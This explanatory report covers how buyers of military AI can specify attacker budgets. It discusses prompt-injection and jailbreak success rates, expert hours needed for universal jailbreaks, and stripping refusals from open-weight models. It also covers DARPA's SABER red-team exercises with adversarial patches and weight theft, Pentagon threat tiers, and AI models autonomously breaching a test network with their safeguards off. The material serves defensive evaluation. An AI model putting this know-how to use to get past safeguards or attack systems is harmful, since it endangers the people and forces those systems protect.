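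Anthropic calls its threat model "deliberately permissive" because the attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets many attempts, whereas a real attacker usually does not know how the target is set up. This is a reasonable objection to reading 90.93% as a forecast, but it is weaker for a military agent built on a commercial model, since the enemy can buy the same model and guess at the tasks. An enemy who could practise on the new model might also do better than the attacker in these tests, because Anthropic says that Gray Swan trained both versions of Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran them unchanged against the new ones.

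A long record of failed attacks does not prove that a system is secure either. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still breach an assistant built on Opus 4.6 that had survived 6,000 attempts. By the earlier rule, 6,000 failures suggest a success rate of at most 0.05% per attempt, but only for attackers like those who had already tried. Even at 0.05%, the chance of a breach in another 1,000 attempts would be about 39%.

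### Hours of expert work

Evaluators can also measure robustness by how long a skilled tester needs to find a working attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, uses this measure for jailbreaks. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, found "universal" jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks work across a range of forbidden requests.

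The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours to defeat the second's, which required a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well once found, so comparing only their success rates would have hidden the roughly 40-fold difference in effort.

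Hours are therefore a useful parameter, but a test of fixed length can mislead in the same way as a fixed number of attempts. The second system would have passed a five-hour acceptance test and failed a ten-hour one. A contract that specifies only "expert testing" lets the supplier choose either length.

The 40-fold increase applies to biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended areas, and not to safeguards in general. The UK AI Security Institute found that the same model could be much easier to break on other requests. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Models with published weights were especially hard to protect, because an attacker can switch off surrounding safeguards and easily remove the model's trained refusals. Differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, so a buyer cannot assume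 that the most capable model on offer is also the hardest to attack.

In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak for cyber requests after six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This result is not evidence of a decline from the earlier seven hours, because the requests and safeguards were different. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a version that users may no longer have, and nobody outside OpenAI has a figure for the updated one.

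All these times come from jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user and sees each answer. An enemy who plants a document may wait days to learn whether it worked, or never find out. The same expert could need much longer to develop a prompt injection against a system they cannot practise on, so a contract should require testers to measure the hours needed for the kind of attack it is meant to cover.

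A single time also doesn't show how the risk grows as an attacker spends longer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models the chance of success as a function of the time an attacker spends, both with and without safeguards. It combines these curves with an estimate of how long attackers persist. If most give up after two hours, safeguards that take seven hours to defeat will stop most of them. A military intelligence service with a team of specialists will probably keep trying for longer than seven hours.

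The same model also includes the possibility that someone publishes a universal jailbreak, after which attackers progress as quickly as if the safeguards were absent. The seven hours of protection therefore applies only to the first attacker, and everyone who obtains the result may need only minutes. An enemy service would have good reason to share a working attack among its units while keeping it from the defender, so the defender might not know that the protection was gone.

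### Parameters to add to the requirement

The contract should define what counts as one attempt, how many attempts the tester gets for each scenario, and whether the tester may revise the attack after a failure. For example, an email that an agent reads twice could count as one attempt or two. The supplier should report the share of attempts that succeed, the share of scenarios with at least one success, and the number of attempts allowed per scenario. Anthropic's browser tests allowed 100 attempts per scenario in late 2025 and ten in February 2026, so the shares of scenarios with at least one success cannot be compared.

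**Tester hours.** Testing effort is best measured in hours of work by people with a stated level of skill, including preparation time before they touch the system. The test report should give the time to the first successful attack for every scenario, and should list the scenarios that survived as "not breached in 40 hours", for example, rather than as secure. If the supplier changes the safeguards after a failure, the testers need a new allocation of hours to test the new version.

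Forty hours of testing by one person is very different from forty hours by the same person directing an automated attacker such as Shade. The contract should say whether testers may use such tools, which ones, and with how much computing power. Forbidding them would be hard to justify when AI is also lowering the cost of cyberattacks for enemies with modest resources. Naming a particular tool is also risky because Shade's results changed so much between versions. The contract could instead require the strongest version available on the date of the test.

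The testers should know which filters surround the model, what each one looks for and what happens when it blocks a request. If the supplier objects that the enemy will not have this information, the buyer can pay for two tests, one by a team that knows the design and one by a team that does not. The buyer can then base acceptance on the informed team's result unless the supplier can show how the design will stay secret for as long as the system is in service.

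## DARPA's SABER exercises with four levels of access

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, plans to attack whole vehicles in the field. Most of the experiments described so far attacked a model alone or an agent in a prepared scenario. DARPA's two-year programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), gives a test team differing amounts of information about a self-driving ground vehicle and a drone, then measures how far the team can degrade them and at what cost. No results were public as of early December 2026. The design is still useful to anyone drafting a requirement, partly because its scoring formula has weaknesses that a contract should avoid.

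### Attacking the whole vehicle

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) invited bids in March 2025. It argues that earlier researchers usually had the model's weights and full control over its input, so their results give a "large upper bound" on what an attack can do. It is unclear how close an enemy would come to that bound in the field. RAND's patches worked far better digitally than in print, which suggests that the gap can be wide.

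Laboratory results can still understate the threat in some respects. Better attacks may exist, and an enemy who breaks into the vehicle's computers has options that most laboratory attackers lacked. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, complains in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that the field has been "overly focused on the model". An enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the pipeline that trains the model.

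SABER's test team combines physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic-warfare attacks, which DARPA abbreviates to PACE. A physical attack might be a patch printed on glare-resistant material. The team could use a cyber attack to steal the weights and design a better patch, or to slip altered images into the model's retraining data. Electronic warfare could subtly disturb a sensor so that the model misreads the scene.

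DARPA does not let the team take over the steering directly, because the attack has to work through the AI. SABER therefore measures the weakness that AI adds, and a buyer would need a separate cyber test to learn whether an enemy could hijack the vehicle by bypassing the AI.

| Exercise | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Normal task | Drive across terrain to a destination | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
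| Test team's aim | Reduce average speed | Reduce the share of missions that succeed |
| Likely sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar and radar | Optical and perhaps thermal |
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

When a bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the team would need to consider effects on several. Exercises with the ground vehicle could therefore provide the evidence that RAND lacked when it predicted that combining sensors would make deception harder.

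Each exercise contains four experiments, in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In the first, the test team sets a baseline using only existing tools. In the later ones it adds tools that contractors have built for SABER, and DARPA wants the team's score to beat the baseline by 10%, then 20%, then 40%. These targets apply to the attacking team, and no vehicle can pass or fail. Making the vehicles more robust is outside the programme's scope, although the test team will share what it learns with their developers.

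### Contracts and timetable

Three awards are public, worth up to about $12.6 million together. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin received a contract worth up to $4,699,075 (HigherGov, *HR001126CE029*), and BAE Systems received one worth up to $3,888,370 (HigherGov). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in the field tests. More awards may follow, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

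DARPA told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025. If the 24 months began in February 2026 instead, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. On that timetable, the test team would have finished three of the four ground-vehicle experiments by the end of November 2026.

The public may never see detailed results from SABER, because participants in the experiments need a Secret-level clearance and DARPA must approve anything they want to publish. A buyer outside the US government should therefore not plan a requirement that depends on SABER figures.

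### What "hidden-box" might mean

A bidder asked whether the scenarios would offer white-box, gray-box, black-box and "no box" access. DARPA answered that it would experiment with the first three and with "hidden-box". The FAQ, the solicitation and the agency's earlier request for information (reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *DARPA RFI*) define neither "hidden-box" nor "gray-box", and researchers use "gray-box" in several incompatible ways.

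DARPA's answer replaced "no box" with "hidden-box", so the two terms may mean the same thing. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* defines a no-box attacker as one who cannot query the target and has neither its parameters nor its training data. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives this attacker a few example inputs that the target would probably classify correctly. The examples have to be few because an attacker with as many as the target's developers had could train a close imitation of the target.

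That last condition excludes even RAND's least informed attacker, which had enough similar images to train a surrogate and succeeded about 75% of the time. A no-box attacker with a few dozen photographs would probably do worse. A tester who took "hidden-box" to mean only "no queries" could therefore report a much higher attack success rate than one who also restricted the data.

"Hidden-box" could also describe an enemy who does not know which sensors the vehicle carries, or even that it uses AI. This meaning seems less likely in SABER, because DARPA says it will give the test team general information about each system and may supply a surrogate. Until DARPA publishes a definition, a contract that uses the term will leave the attacker's knowledge and access undefined. Listing what the tester receives would be safer, for example "public brochures and 50 photographs of the vehicle, but no queries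 and no technical documents".

### Access that the team receives or has to win

DARPA's documents differ on how the test team gets its access. According to the solicitation, the team will receive no credentials or model weights before it attacks. According to the FAQ, dated almost three weeks later, the team will receive "different amounts" of information so that DARPA can study the effect of access. DARPA might therefore give the team white-box access in some experiments, or the team might have it only if it steals the weights.

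The two designs answer different questions. If the tester receives the weights, the result shows what an enemy could do after stealing them. If the tester has to steal them, the result also depends on the vehicle's cyber defences. The overall chance of a successful attack combines both:

chance of success = (chance of theft × success rate with the weights) + (chance of no theft × success rate without them)

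Suppose an enemy has a 20% chance of stealing the weights, and an attack works 90% of the time with the weights and 10% without them. The attack's overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. A buyer needs all three original figures to decide whether to spend money on the network or the model, because the 26% alone doesn't show that perfect network security would lower the chance to 10%.

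The chance of theft is the hardest of the three to measure. A test team that fails to steal the weights in one week has not shown that an intelligence service would fail in two years. For an acceptance test of the model, it therefore makes sense to give the test team the weights and test the computer network separately. An exercise like SABER, in which the team may have to break in first, is better for finding routes of attack that nobody had considered.

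Comparing the access levels fairly is also difficult. People who study a model's weights in month 3 will still know about them in month 6, so either the black-box trials have to come first or a different team has to run them. If the team gets more access in later experiments, DARPA will not be able to tell how much of a 40% improvement came from the new tools rather than the extra access. Testing every access level in every experiment would avoid this, but would leave fewer trials for each level.

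Dividing a fixed number of trials among four levels of access makes the estimate for each level less precise. If a drone completes 8 of 20 missions under attack, its success rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 64%. If the team divides those 20 missions equally among the four levels, each level gets five. Two successes in five is also 40%, but the interval is about 5% to 85%, too wide to rank the levels. DARPA's published plans do not give the number of trials.

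### The scoring formula

DARPA scores the test team with a single number, which the solicitation calls the AI Red Team Effectiveness Metric and the programme's slides call R:

R = 1 ÷ (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack as a fraction of its performance without an attack. If a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 8 km/h under attack, P is 0.4. T is the time the attack takes and C is its cost, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights θP, θT and θC set the importance of each and add up to 1. Low values of P, T and C are good for the attacker, so a quick, cheap and damaging attack gets a high R.

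P is unclear for the drone. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the slides for a meeting with bidders, defines P as N ÷ B, where N is performance under attack and B is performance without an attack. For the ground vehicle, both are average speeds, so the ratio makes sense. For the drone, the slides give N as the mission *failure* rate but B as the mission success rate.

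Suppose the drone succeeds on 80% of missions normally and on 20% under attack. Dividing the success rate under attack by the normal success rate gives P = 0.25, which indicates a badly degraded drone. Dividing the 80% failure rate under attack by the normal 80% success rate gives P = 1, as if the attack had done nothing. If a stronger attack makes every mission fail, the first method gives 0, while the second gives 1.25 and lowers the attackers' score. DARPA presumably means the first method, because the solicitation requires P to lie between zero and one and to compare the same measure with and without the attack.

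The slides also call 1/R a proxy for operational security risk. But a more damaging or cheaper attack raises R, so 1/R would fall as the danger grew. This looks like a slip, and 1/R would make more sense as a measure of resistance.

The larger difficulty is that which attack wins can depend on the weights. Team A slows the vehicle to 40% of its normal speed, but needs a lot of time and money (P = 0.4, T = 0.5, C = 0.5). Team B slows it only to 70%, but does so quickly and cheaply (P = 0.7, T = 0.1, C = 0.1). With equal weights, Team A's score is 1 ÷ [(0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 3], or 2.14. The last column of the table shows a team that does nothing (P = 1, T = 0, C = 0).

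| Weights for P, T and C | Team A | Team B | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 2.14 | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 2.38 | 1.72 | 1.25 |

Team B wins with equal weights, and Team A wins when performance counts for 80%. If time and cost split the remaining weight equally, Team A leads once performance counts for more than about 57%. Both sets of weights are reasonable. A commander whose supply vehicles must arrive before dark may care mostly about lost speed, while one who expects hundreds of small attacks may worry more about cheap attacks.

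With equal weights, doing nothing also beats Team A, which cut the vehicle's speed by more than half. DARPA may avoid this through its choice of weights or the way it rescales time and cost, but the formula itself doesn't prevent it. Anyone who adapts the metric should require a minimum effect before an attack earns a score.

The improvement targets have a similar weakness. If Team A's 2.14 were the baseline, the 40% target would be 3.00, which the team could reach by cutting T and C from 0.5 to 0.3 each, without slowing the vehicle any further. That would be real progress for the attackers, but a reader who saw only "40% more effective" might wrongly conclude that the vehicle had become slower under attack.

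Scores from the two exercises may not be comparable either. After each baseline experiment, DARPA will decide how to rescale time and cost, and it may use different weights for the ground vehicle and the drone. An attack that takes 10 hours has T = 0.5 if the scale ends at 20 hours and T = 0.1 if it ends at 100.

The solicitation presents the metric as a way to explore trade-offs between damage, time and cost, which it can be if DARPA keeps the three measurements alongside the score. In a contract, a single score would let a supplier offset a dangerous weakness by showing that the attack was expensive. Separate limits on damage, time and cost would prevent this.

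### Measuring the attacker's budget or fixing it

DARPA sets no advance limit on the test team's computing power, but will count how much the team uses when calculating effectiveness. This suits research because nobody yet knows how much computing power attacks on complete military vehicles need, and a cap would hide any attack that needed slightly more than it allowed. A pass-or-fail test, by contrast, needs a budget fixed before it starts.

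Suppose a test team tries three attacks on a ground vehicle and records what each one took:

| Attack | Hours of work | Cost | Speed the vehicle keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch copied from published research | 8 | $2,000 | 90% |
| Patch designed on a surrogate | 60 | $15,000 | 65% |
| Patch designed with stolen weights | 300 | $120,000 | 30% |

A researcher would report all three rows, but a buyer who requires the vehicle to keep half its normal speed also has to specify the attacker's budget. The vehicle passes against an attacker with 100 hours and $50,000 and fails against one with 400 hours and $150,000. If the parties settle the budget only after seeing the table, the supplier will argue for the smaller one and a buyer who has doubts about the purchase will argue for the larger. Suppliers also need to know the budget before they bid, because a vehicle that can survive the third attack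 will probably cost more to build.

Measured budgets can still help a buyer choose the fixed budget for a requirement. The table shows that the vehicle's performance falls below the requirement between 60 and 300 hours of work, so the buyer can ask intelligence analysts whether the expected enemy would put in that much work. DARPA tells bidders to consider research and development costs because these will affect the metric. An enemy who has spent $120,000 designing one patch may be able to print the next for a few dollars, so a contract that fixes a budget in money has to state whether it covers the first attack, including its development, or each later use.

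Time limits also have to be specified carefully. DARPA says each experiment will last at least seven days, but the contractors also have two or three months between experiments to improve their tools. A contract that copied the seven days without the preparation would describe a much weaker attacker. DARPA's documents also define attack time differently. In the slides, T is the time needed to generate the attack, while the solicitation also includes the time needed to deliver it. If a tester counted only delivery, a patch that takes three weeks to design and ten minutes to put in place would have a T of ten minutes.

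SABER also has the same government team plan the exercises, help carry out the attacks and evaluate the results. This may speed up learning in a research programme, but in an acceptance test a supplier could reasonably object if the people trying to break the vehicle also decided when their budget had run out.

A buyer can fix the attack budget and still learn what a successful attack requires if the contract divides the test into two separate stages. In the first stage, the tester works up to the agreed limits, and that result alone decides acceptance. In the second, the tester continues beyond those limits and records the time, money and access used in the first attack that succeeds. If the vehicle passed at 100 hours but failed at 110, the buyer would have good reason to pay for improvements before the enemy could mount such an attack.

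## The Defense Science Board's six threat tiers and the Pentagon's four

A buyer who fixes the attacker's budget before a test needs a basis for the figures. The Pentagon already grades attackers by skill, funding and organisation when it plans the defence of its computer systems. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, published a scale of six adversary tiers. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, added a separate four-tier scale to weapon requirements in 2017 and expanded it to five tiers in 2022. Either scale can help a buyer judge how much time and money an enemy has and how likely it is to steal a model's weights, but neither specifies how many queries a tester should allow or how large a patch to print.

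### From borrowed code to spies

The six tiers come from the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), an 18-month study by a 24-member task force. The task force concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. Much weaker attackers also succeeded in exercises, where small Pentagon test teams using tools from the internet disrupted US forces so badly that organisers typically had to restart without the cyber attack.

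| Tier | Attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Uses malicious code that other people wrote | An email from a stranger that contains malicious code |
| II | Writes tools to exploit publicly known flaws | An infected attachment that seems to come from someone the victim knows |
| III | Finds and uses unknown flaws, often to steal data and sell it | None given |
| IV | Well-funded criminal or state teams that find new flaws | The Flame virus; the 2008 breach of classified US networks |
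| V | States that plant flaws in products during design, manufacture or supply | Modified hardware inserted into a target system |
| VI | States that combine cyber attacks with all their other military and intelligence means, at scale | Soviet bugging of US embassy typewriters |

The board also graded the tiers by the investment an attacker needs to operate at each. It said Tiers V and VI require billions of dollars and years of work. At the low end, it reported that criminals sold ready-made attack toolkits for $40 to $4,000, and that almost anyone could use one to exploit a known flaw that the victim had not fixed.

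The typewriter operation, which the United States named Project GUNMAN, shows what the top of the scale involves. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM electric typewriters with hidden transmitters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad, and sent nearly every keystroke to a Soviet listening post. The Americans learned of it only through a tip from another country's intelligence service. Recovering the machines and finding the modification then took several months and about 25 engineers with X-ray equipment. The board thought a modern version was very feasible. An altered chip could behave normally during testing and misbehave only when it met a trigger, such as a particular input or location. A robustness test of a drone's image classifier would probably miss such a chip, however many queries the tester made.

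The board adds three cautions for test writers about strong attackers. One is that strong attackers use the simplest method that works, partly to hide among weaker attackers and keep their best techniques secret. A test against a Tier VI enemy therefore has to include Tier I methods.

States may also use criminals or other groups as proxies and lend them capabilities above their own tier. A buyer who expects to face only a militia therefore cannot assume that the militia will use only what it could develop itself.

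The top two tiers differ largely in scale. Tier VI methods might penetrate almost any target given enough time, but each operation is expensive, and Tier VI states stand out because they have the money, people and equipment to run many at once. The tier therefore describes an enemy's total resources, not how much of them it would commit to defeating one vehicle's classifier.

The board used its tiers to set priorities. It judged that well-executed defences can stop attackers in Tiers I and II, but that the Pentagon also needs ways to limit the damage after a breach by those in Tiers III and IV. It thought a full defence against Tiers V and VI was impossible, so the country would have to rely partly on deterrence. Because the Pentagon could not afford to protect every system against the top tiers, the board proposed isolating and hardening a few systems, for example 20 aircraft out of a fleet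 of hundreds. This is a sensible use of tiers, but it does not produce an acceptance test. The task force found no metrics that could directly determine or predict a system's security.

### Tiers in weapon requirements

In 2015 the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the Joint Staff to improve the cyber requirements for weapons. Testers kept finding the same serious vulnerabilities in almost every system, often after they had become very expensive to fix. The Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022) attributes this pattern to requirements documents that contained no binding thresholds for cyber performance. The Joint Staff created the Cyber Survivability Endorsement to review whether a requirements document covers cyber attack adequately. Between January 2017 and July 2022 it reviewed more than 340 documents covering more than 200 systems.

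The review needed a standard description of the enemy. *New DoD Approach on the Cyber Survivability of Weapon Systems* (Davidson, Pitcher and Correia) notes that many tier models already existed. The Joint Staff worked with the Defense Intelligence Agency to declassify one with four tiers, so the four-tier model seems to have a separate origin from the board's six. The 2022 guide added a fifth tier, and *DoD's Cyber Survivability Endorsement* (Pitcher, 2023) gives the new wording in full.

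| Tier | In 2017 | From 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Nascent | Little or no organised capability; knows only public information | Much the same; willing to exploit known flaws |
| 2, Limited | Uses public tools against easily reached, unencrypted networks | Also uses customised tools and exploits unknown flaws |
| 3, Moderate | Uses customised malware; reaches more isolated networks; briefly disrupts critical infrastructure | A well-resourced state-level attacker; also gets some tools from the tiers above |
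| 4, Advanced | Runs long, complex operations that combine several kinds of intelligence | Much the same, with Russian military intelligence and the Chinese group APT-41 as examples |
| 5, Extreme | No such tier | Moves through networks undetected with custom tools; attacks supply chains; Russia's foreign intelligence service is the example |

The label "Limited" therefore describes a much stronger attacker in 2022 than in 2017. The ability to exploit unknown flaws, which the Defense Science Board places at Tier III and above, now appears in the Joint Staff's second tier. Tier numbers are also ambiguous. A requirement to resist "a Tier IV adversary" could mean an organised criminal team on the board's scale, the most capable states on the 2017 scale, or the second-highest grade on the current one. If a contract uses a tier at all, it has to name the scale and the version.

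The Joint Staff combines the tier with three other scores to place the system in a risk category. The 2022 guide sets out five steps:

1. Choose the mission type, from 1 for systems such as accounting software to 5 for nuclear deterrence.
2. Choose the adversary threat tier, from 1 to 5.
3. Choose the cyber dependency level, from 0 to 5. It reflects how far the system needs digital technology to move, shoot and communicate, how connected it is, and how well the enemy knows its technology.
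4. Choose the impact level, from 1 to 5, according to how much a compromise would harm the mission.
5. Use the four scores to set the risk category, from 0 to 5.

The guide allows several ways of doing the last step. The simplest, the high-water mark, takes the highest of the four scores:

risk category = max(mission type, threat tier, dependency level, impact level)

In the guide's sample requirement, the scores are 3, 4, 4 and 3, so the category is 4. Other methods rely on expert judgement and can give very different results. For an organisational support system with a dependency level of 4 and a score of 1 on everything else, the guide suggests that the category could be 1, whereas the high-water mark would make it 4. Pitcher's advice on scoring, "Scrutinize, but don't agonize!", suits an early planning document better than a contract.

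The choice of method matters because the Joint Staff's model text for each category includes a description of the enemy. Under the category 4 text, the system "must survive and operate in an advanced cyber-contested environment", and the examples of the threat are Russian military intelligence and APT-41. Because the description depends on the category, it may not match the tier chosen in step 2. If analysts in the sample case had expected only a tier 2 enemy, the dependency level of 4 would still have put the system in category 4, and the unedited text would have described a tier 4 enemy. The category can also be lower than the tier, in which case the guide requires a statement in the document acknowledging and accepting the risk.

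The model text then lists protections, such as layered defences with no single point of failure. The guide also provides wording for ten "cyber survivability attributes", which include controlling access, detecting anomalies and recovering after an attack. It suggests one to three of them for a category 1 system and five to seven for category 3. The system's military sponsor fills in numbers such as how many seconds the system may take to report an anomaly and how many hours it may take to recover. These numbers all describe the defended system, and none limits the attacker's hours, money or attempts. Two testers could therefore apply the same requirement with very different amounts of effort.

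The Joint Staff intends sponsors to adapt this wording to each system, but some have pasted it in unchanged. Tom Andress, a Pentagon cyber survivability analyst, says in SIGNAL's *Chasing a Moving Cyber Target*, "When we see the attributes copied word-by-word, we worry." Andress takes this as a sign that designers have not asked the right questions or do not think the process applies to them.

The ten attributes also don't cover inputs designed to fool an AI model, even though the 2022 guide treats a requirement for AI as a reason to settle the dependency level early. An enemy can paint a truck to deceive a drone without needing a password, an open port or a data link, so a drone could meet all ten attributes and still fail to recognise the truck.

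### After the 2025 reform

The endorsement was mandatory only for programmes that went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the Pentagon's central process for approving requirements. Several faster routes for buying weapons were already outside it. On 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, signed a memo ending JCIDS, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025). They gave the department 120 days to close it and returned control of requirements to the army, navy and other services after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*.

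The replacement took effect on 15 January 2026. A Pentagon briefing, *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, contrasts the "mandated certifications" of the old process with certifications delegated to the services in the new one. The council of senior officers that used to validate service requirements now concentrates on problems that affect the joint force. The briefing does not name the Cyber Survivability Endorsement, but the rule that made it compulsory ended with JCIDS, so its use now probably depends on each service.

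The tiers may well survive. Pitcher reported in 2023 that the services were voluntarily adopting the endorsement for programmes outside JCIDS because they saw that it reduced costs and risks. But a supplier reading a requirements document written in 2026 can no longer assume that the Joint Staff has checked it for a threat tier, so a buyer who wants a tier should specify it in the document.

### Applying tiers to attacks on AI

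Both scales were designed for attacks on computer networks, so a buyer of military AI has to work out which parts of an AI threat model the scales can be used to specify.

| Parameter | What a tier indicates | What else decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of weights and training data | The chance of theft | Whether the model or data is already public |
| Knowledge of defences | The chance of getting documents or recruiting an insider | Exports, leaks and captured manuals |
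| Query budget | Little | Who can reach the running system, and whether the enemy has a copy |
| Perturbation budget | Little for objects in the scene | Surfaces, cameras and human observers |
| Attempt budget | Whether the enemy can run many operations at once | How often the mission exposes the system |
| Time, money and staff | Total resources | How much the enemy would spend on this target |

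Tiers are most useful for estimating the chance that an enemy steals the weights. A Tier VI state can bribe or blackmail an employee as well as break into the contractor's network, and the Defense Science Board reported that the Pentagon and its contractors had already suffered "staggering losses" of design information. In the earlier example of DARPA's test vehicle, an attack worked 90% of the time with the weights and 10% without them. If a small group had a 1% chance of stealing the weights and a major state had a 60% chance, their overall chances of success would be:

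small group: 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 10% ≈ 11%

major state: 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 10% = 58%

The tier changes only the chance of theft, so a tester still has to measure the 90% and 10% success rates. If the supplier built the system on a model whose weights are public, neither attacker needs to steal them, and both succeed 90% of the time.

The threat tier is a much weaker guide to how many queries an attacker can make. An insurgent group with a captured drone may be able to make unlimited queries, while a major state without one may be unable to make any. The Joint Staff's method scores connectivity and the enemy's access to the technology under cyber dependency, separately from the threat tier. A buyer can likewise state the enemy's access separately, based on where the system will operate and how many copies the buyer expects to lose.

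Beyond a modest sum, more money does not let an enemy use a larger patch either. Almost any enemy could afford Woo and Lee's paper roof sheet, and a richer one would still be limited by the same car roof and camera. Tiers do help specify where an enemy can alter the input. A state that can plant a modified chip in the system can alter the recorded image, or make the processor give the wrong answer without changing the image. A limit on patch area in square metres would be the wrong budget for such an enemy.

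The number of attempts depends partly on the enemy's organisation, because a large service can run many operations at once. But one person can email a thousand prompt injections to an AI agent, and how many the agent reads depends on its workload. For vehicles, the limit is the number of times a drone flies over them.

**A weak attacker with white-box power.** Suppose a lone attacker with no special skill downloads free attack software and the published model on which a military classifier is based. This attacker is Tier I on the board's scale, because they depend on other people's code, but white-box on the AI scale. The board partly anticipated this problem, noting that low-tier attackers can use very sophisticated tools that others have developed and exposed. If the classifier is an ordinary undefended model and the attacker can alter image files, its robust accuracy may be close to zero,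 as it was for the undefended model on the RobustBench leaderboard.

**A top-tier state with one try.** Suppose a major power wants to hide a launcher from a drone that will pass overhead once. It has failed to steal the classifier's weights, has no copy to query, and will not learn whether its camouflage worked until it is too late to change it. It therefore has to rely on a transfer attack. Against the defended models that Djilani and colleagues tested, transfer attacks succeeded far less often than white-box attacks. Those attacks altered pixels rather than physical objects, but the gap shows how a lack of access could cancel out an advantage in resources.

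The state could also download any published model, and if both attackers face the same system in the same circumstances, the stronger one can normally do everything the weaker one can. The weaker attacker has the advantage in these two cases because the circumstances differ, and a tier does not specify them. If a buyer writes only "Tier VI" into a requirement, the tester has to choose whether to give the attacker the weights or one blind attempt.

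### The case for keeping tiers

Tiers do have one advantage over a list of AI parameters, because intelligence agencies can assess them. An analyst can say with some confidence whether a system is likely to face Russian military intelligence or a local militia, but few could say whether the enemy will submit 1,000 queries or 10,000. The 2022 guide links the tier to the intelligence threat reports issued throughout a programme's life, so the expected enemy can change with new reports.

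Sponsors can also use the unclassified scale before analysts have produced a threat report for the system, when design changes are still cheap. The descriptions became more concrete after US agencies publicly attributed attacks to Russia and China in 2021. "We can now say Russia; before, we had to wink," Steve Pitcher, the Joint Staff analyst who wrote the 2023 briefing, told SIGNAL.

Another advantage of threat tiers is that many programme offices already know what they are, after reviews of more than 200 systems, whereas terms such as "perturbation budget" will be new to most. A tier also helps to settle which enemies the buyer is willing to pay to resist, which has to be decided before any technical test. The Defense Science Board's judgement that not every system can withstand the top tiers applies to AI as well. A classifier that sorts routine maintenance photographs does not need the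 same protection as one that guides a weapon.

A tier is therefore best used to justify the figures in a threat model. A programme office might ask analysts what a tier 3 enemy could plausibly do against a particular drone, and be told, for example, "two specialists for three months, a captured copy within a year, and no access to the training data". The contract can then state those assumptions, and the tester can work from them without interpreting the tier. Turning a tier into figures takes judgement, and two analysts may disagree, but the supplier will see the result before bidding. Security certifiers have tried to make such judgements more uniform by awarding points for time, expertise and access, while RAND has defined attacker categories for the theft of model weights.

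### How AI changes the price of a tier

Threat tiers depend on skill being scarce. The Defense Science Board could treat the discovery of new vulnerabilities as a mark of Tiers III and IV because it required expensive experts, but AI systems can now do some of that work cheaply.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, had stronger security controls than the institute's earlier test networks. Its designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

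| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in 11 runs; an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

The run counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network under the same conditions. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

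The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which are meant to stop the public from using the models for attacks. No security team was watching the network, although a good one might have noticed an intrusion that lasted more than five hours. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A real attack on a defended contractor could therefore cost much more than the test's $168, or fail.

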